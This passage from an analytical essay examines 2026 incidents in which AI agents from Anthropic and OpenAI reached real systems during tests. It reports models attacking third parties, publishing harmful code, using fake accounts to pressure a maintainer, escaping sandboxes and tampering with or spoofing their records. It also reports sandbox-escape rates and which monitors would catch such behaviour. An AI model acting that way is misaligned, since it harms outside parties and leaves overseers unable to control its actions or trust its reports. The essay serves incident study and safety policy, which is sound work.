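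Many of these changes were unfinished in August, and OpenAI was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. It warned that "Future incidents may not resemble this one" and said it wanted methods that would also work against unfamiliar problems. That is a better aim than blocking one more route, but it is much harder for an outsider to check.

### Anthropic's first explanation

Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, to look for cases in which a model might have reached the internet. It stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day. It had found three incidents by 24 July and published an account on 30 July.

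Three incidents at Anthropic involved test environments built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system, then identified the company as real and stopped.

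Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of *alignment*, which is how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. The harness is the software that runs the model in a test. Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed, perhaps reasonably, that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. It expressed "cautious optimism", partly because its newest model had stopped, but added that Mythos 5 had gone too far whatever it believed, and that this called for more training.

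### Two revisions

On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified two alignment problems in addition to the operational failure. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to finish a narrow task. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

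On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. Anthropic also withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, because those claims relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning.

Experiments had given the company reason to doubt that Mythos 5 acted as it did only because it had been told it had no internet access. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from its incident separately, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified about 1 per cent as real. The model could evidently recognise signs that a system was real, even though it rarely did so during the incident.

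The researchers also replayed the run from points before the model did any harm, adding evidence that the systems were real. From one of these points, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. An unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan, but in 22 per cent of replays the model still looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

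The internal research model's decision to stop after it recognised a real company may have been lucky. When researchers restarted the run from the moment of recognition, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If it had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43 per cent of the time. But Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and the model might have carried on.

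The first explanation was partly right, since Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the connection had been closed. Its mistake was to include a claim about the models' beliefs before anyone had tested it. Publishing quickly was still useful, because neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached had noticed the intrusion. Aviation investigators handle the conflict between speed and accuracy by issuing separate preliminary and final reports. Anthropic could have published the same facts on 30 July and left the cause open. To its credit, it publicly corrected the record within six weeks.

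### What a closed connection would have left

If Anthropic had kept to its first explanation, it might have repaired the network settings and done little else. Another set of tests suggests that this would have left a problem in the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model still went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted harmful code to a software project and used fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. AISI found no real-world harm.

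Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated this test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies, so the problem was not confined to Anthropic's training or Irregular's network. At OpenAI, the agents started without an open connection and found their own way out.

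The network repair still matters. AISI argues that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves badly, and it improved its own security as well as investigating the model. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack. It also found that the filters in one of its products would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely.

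In July, Anthropic suggested that a clearer prompt would probably have kept the models off the internet. It now asks partners to specify in every prompt which systems are off limits, and to phrase this as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a claim about the environment. Replays of the Mythos 5 incident suggest that an instruction may not be enough. When researchers inserted a reminder of the limits immediately before a harmful action, the model stopped 90 per cent of the time, but it stopped only 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The original run lasted more than 1,800 actions, so an instruction at the start would have been a long way back. But these replays began when the model was already doing something harmful, and an early instruction might have kept it from starting.

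Giving a model a way to end its task would probably work better than adding another line to its prompt. The internal research model began looking elsewhere after its target had shut down and its task had become impossible. In replays from that moment, researchers gave it a command to end the task without penalty, and it used the command every time within four turns. When the replays started later, after it had begun to wonder whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time. In the January incident, the model tried to abort its task, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it, and it tried seven more times. A working way to give up is an engineered fix for a condition that also helped cause the OpenAI incident.

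### Testing newer models on old incidents

Replaying a recorded run shows how a model responds partway through an incident. To see whether its models would get into an incident on their own, Anthropic also built simulated versions and ran the models through them from the beginning. In one simulation, the models could solve the task only by going outside the permitted systems. Researchers counted severely harmful actions, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In another set of scenarios, researchers gave the models ordinary coding work that they could not finish without testing or breaking the sandbox's limits.

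| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Coding runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, but Mythos 5 was unusually bad, so almost any successor would have looked like an improvement. The two newer models did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, versions of which had caused two of the four incidents. The results for leaving the sandbox are stronger evidence of progress, because both newer models did better than every earlier model in the table.

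Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it did find a probable contributor. It had trained two versions of the model, including one trained on tasks that reward accepting failure instead of getting round an obstacle. Anthropic released the other version because staff found it more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. It now considers this a mistake. It had given usability more weight than a weak warning sign, as OpenAI had with the flattering GPT-4o update.

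A later experiment supports this diagnosis. Researchers took a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 and continued its training with a wider range of such tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for motivated reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the Mythos 5 that Anthropic released. Because both came from the same partly trained model, this is better evidence for the training fix than a comparison between different generations.

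Anthropic gives several reasons to be careful with the rates of bad behaviour in its simulations. The software that runs them is designed to provoke such behaviour, and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in real use. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also took severely harmful actions only after correctly concluding that they were in a simulation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they are more aware of being tested. A model that recognises a simulation might behave worse because nothing real is at stake, or better because somebody is probably watching, so the rates could be too high or too low. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence anyway. That seems sensible,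 because Mythos 5 also called the real internet a simulation.

Anthropic also replayed the records to test its monitors. It found that its new monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. An existing monitor that reviews records afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Without the replay, Anthropic might have kept relying on that monitor.

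### What outside reviewers could see

OpenAI brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse its incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the sightings in May, the 27 June decision to continue and the failed repair. The outside analysis could therefore explain much more about the agents than about the decisions of OpenAI's staff, which OpenAI itself described.

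noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises the findings. METR worked at OpenAI for six days without payment. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. The summary also reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined were "spoofed". OpenAI found that agents had sometimes tried to tamper with their records, but that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its monitors used. The two findings may concern different records, but investigators clearly cannot take an agent's own account of a run for granted.

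Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. For an initial eight weeks, it gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. But a company that invites reviewers can still limit what they publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping competitors, which is a legitimate concern, and METR was free to disclose the redactions, but readers still have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

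### How far the comparison with aviation goes

These incidents resemble the earlier accidents in several ways. Anthropic and Irregular did not know their connection was open, just as the crew of the *Gettysburg* did not know their identification equipment was faulty. Anthropic relied on the configuration of one environment, much as MCAS relied on one sensor. Explanations also came quickly. Boeing issued its bulletin eight days after the first 737 MAX crash, and Anthropic published its first diagnosis six days after finding the incidents.

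AI companies can rerun an incident, which is a great advantage. Anthropic could put Mythos 5 back in roughly the same situation, change one thing, and see what it did, as many times as it liked. Investigators put pilots in a simulator after flight 302, but they could not bring back the same captain, unaware of what was coming, and test him with one warning changed. An AI company can learn within days whether a change has reduced a common failure, while a plant with rare accidents may have to wait decades. AI companies therefore have less excuse for announcing a fix they have not tested.

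But the results go out of date quickly. Airbus could write a procedure for one type of data unit and expect that unit to behave the same way the following year. Anthropic's four incidents involved four different models, and by September it had released newer ones. A fix that works on one model may not work on the next, and Mythos 5 was worse than its predecessors on some of these tests. The company has to repeat the replays for every release and also invent new scenarios, because a more capable model may find options that an older one missed. Anthropic has made its simulated incidents part of its standard pre-release testing, but expects that other gaps remain.

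Unlike most machines, agents also search for weaknesses. The fault in the Therac-25's counter caused harm only when an operator happened to press a button at the wrong moment. An agent with an impossible task may try one approach after another for hours, and thousands of runs may be doing the same. A gap that someone would rarely find by accident can then become quite likely to cause trouble. This strengthens the case for using several independent barriers and for not giving agents impossible tasks.

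### What the law requires after an incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must state the date, why the event qualifies, a short description of it and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law does not require the report to identify a cause or a corrective action.

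The law's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Most of the categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face incident qualifies. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

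The European Union asks for more. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and "possible corrective measures" without undue delay. The accompanying voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, also calls for a root cause analysis. It is less clear how these duties apply to a model that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Neither the European reporting duty nor California's requires some measure of whether the corrective action worked, which American nuclear inspectors look for.
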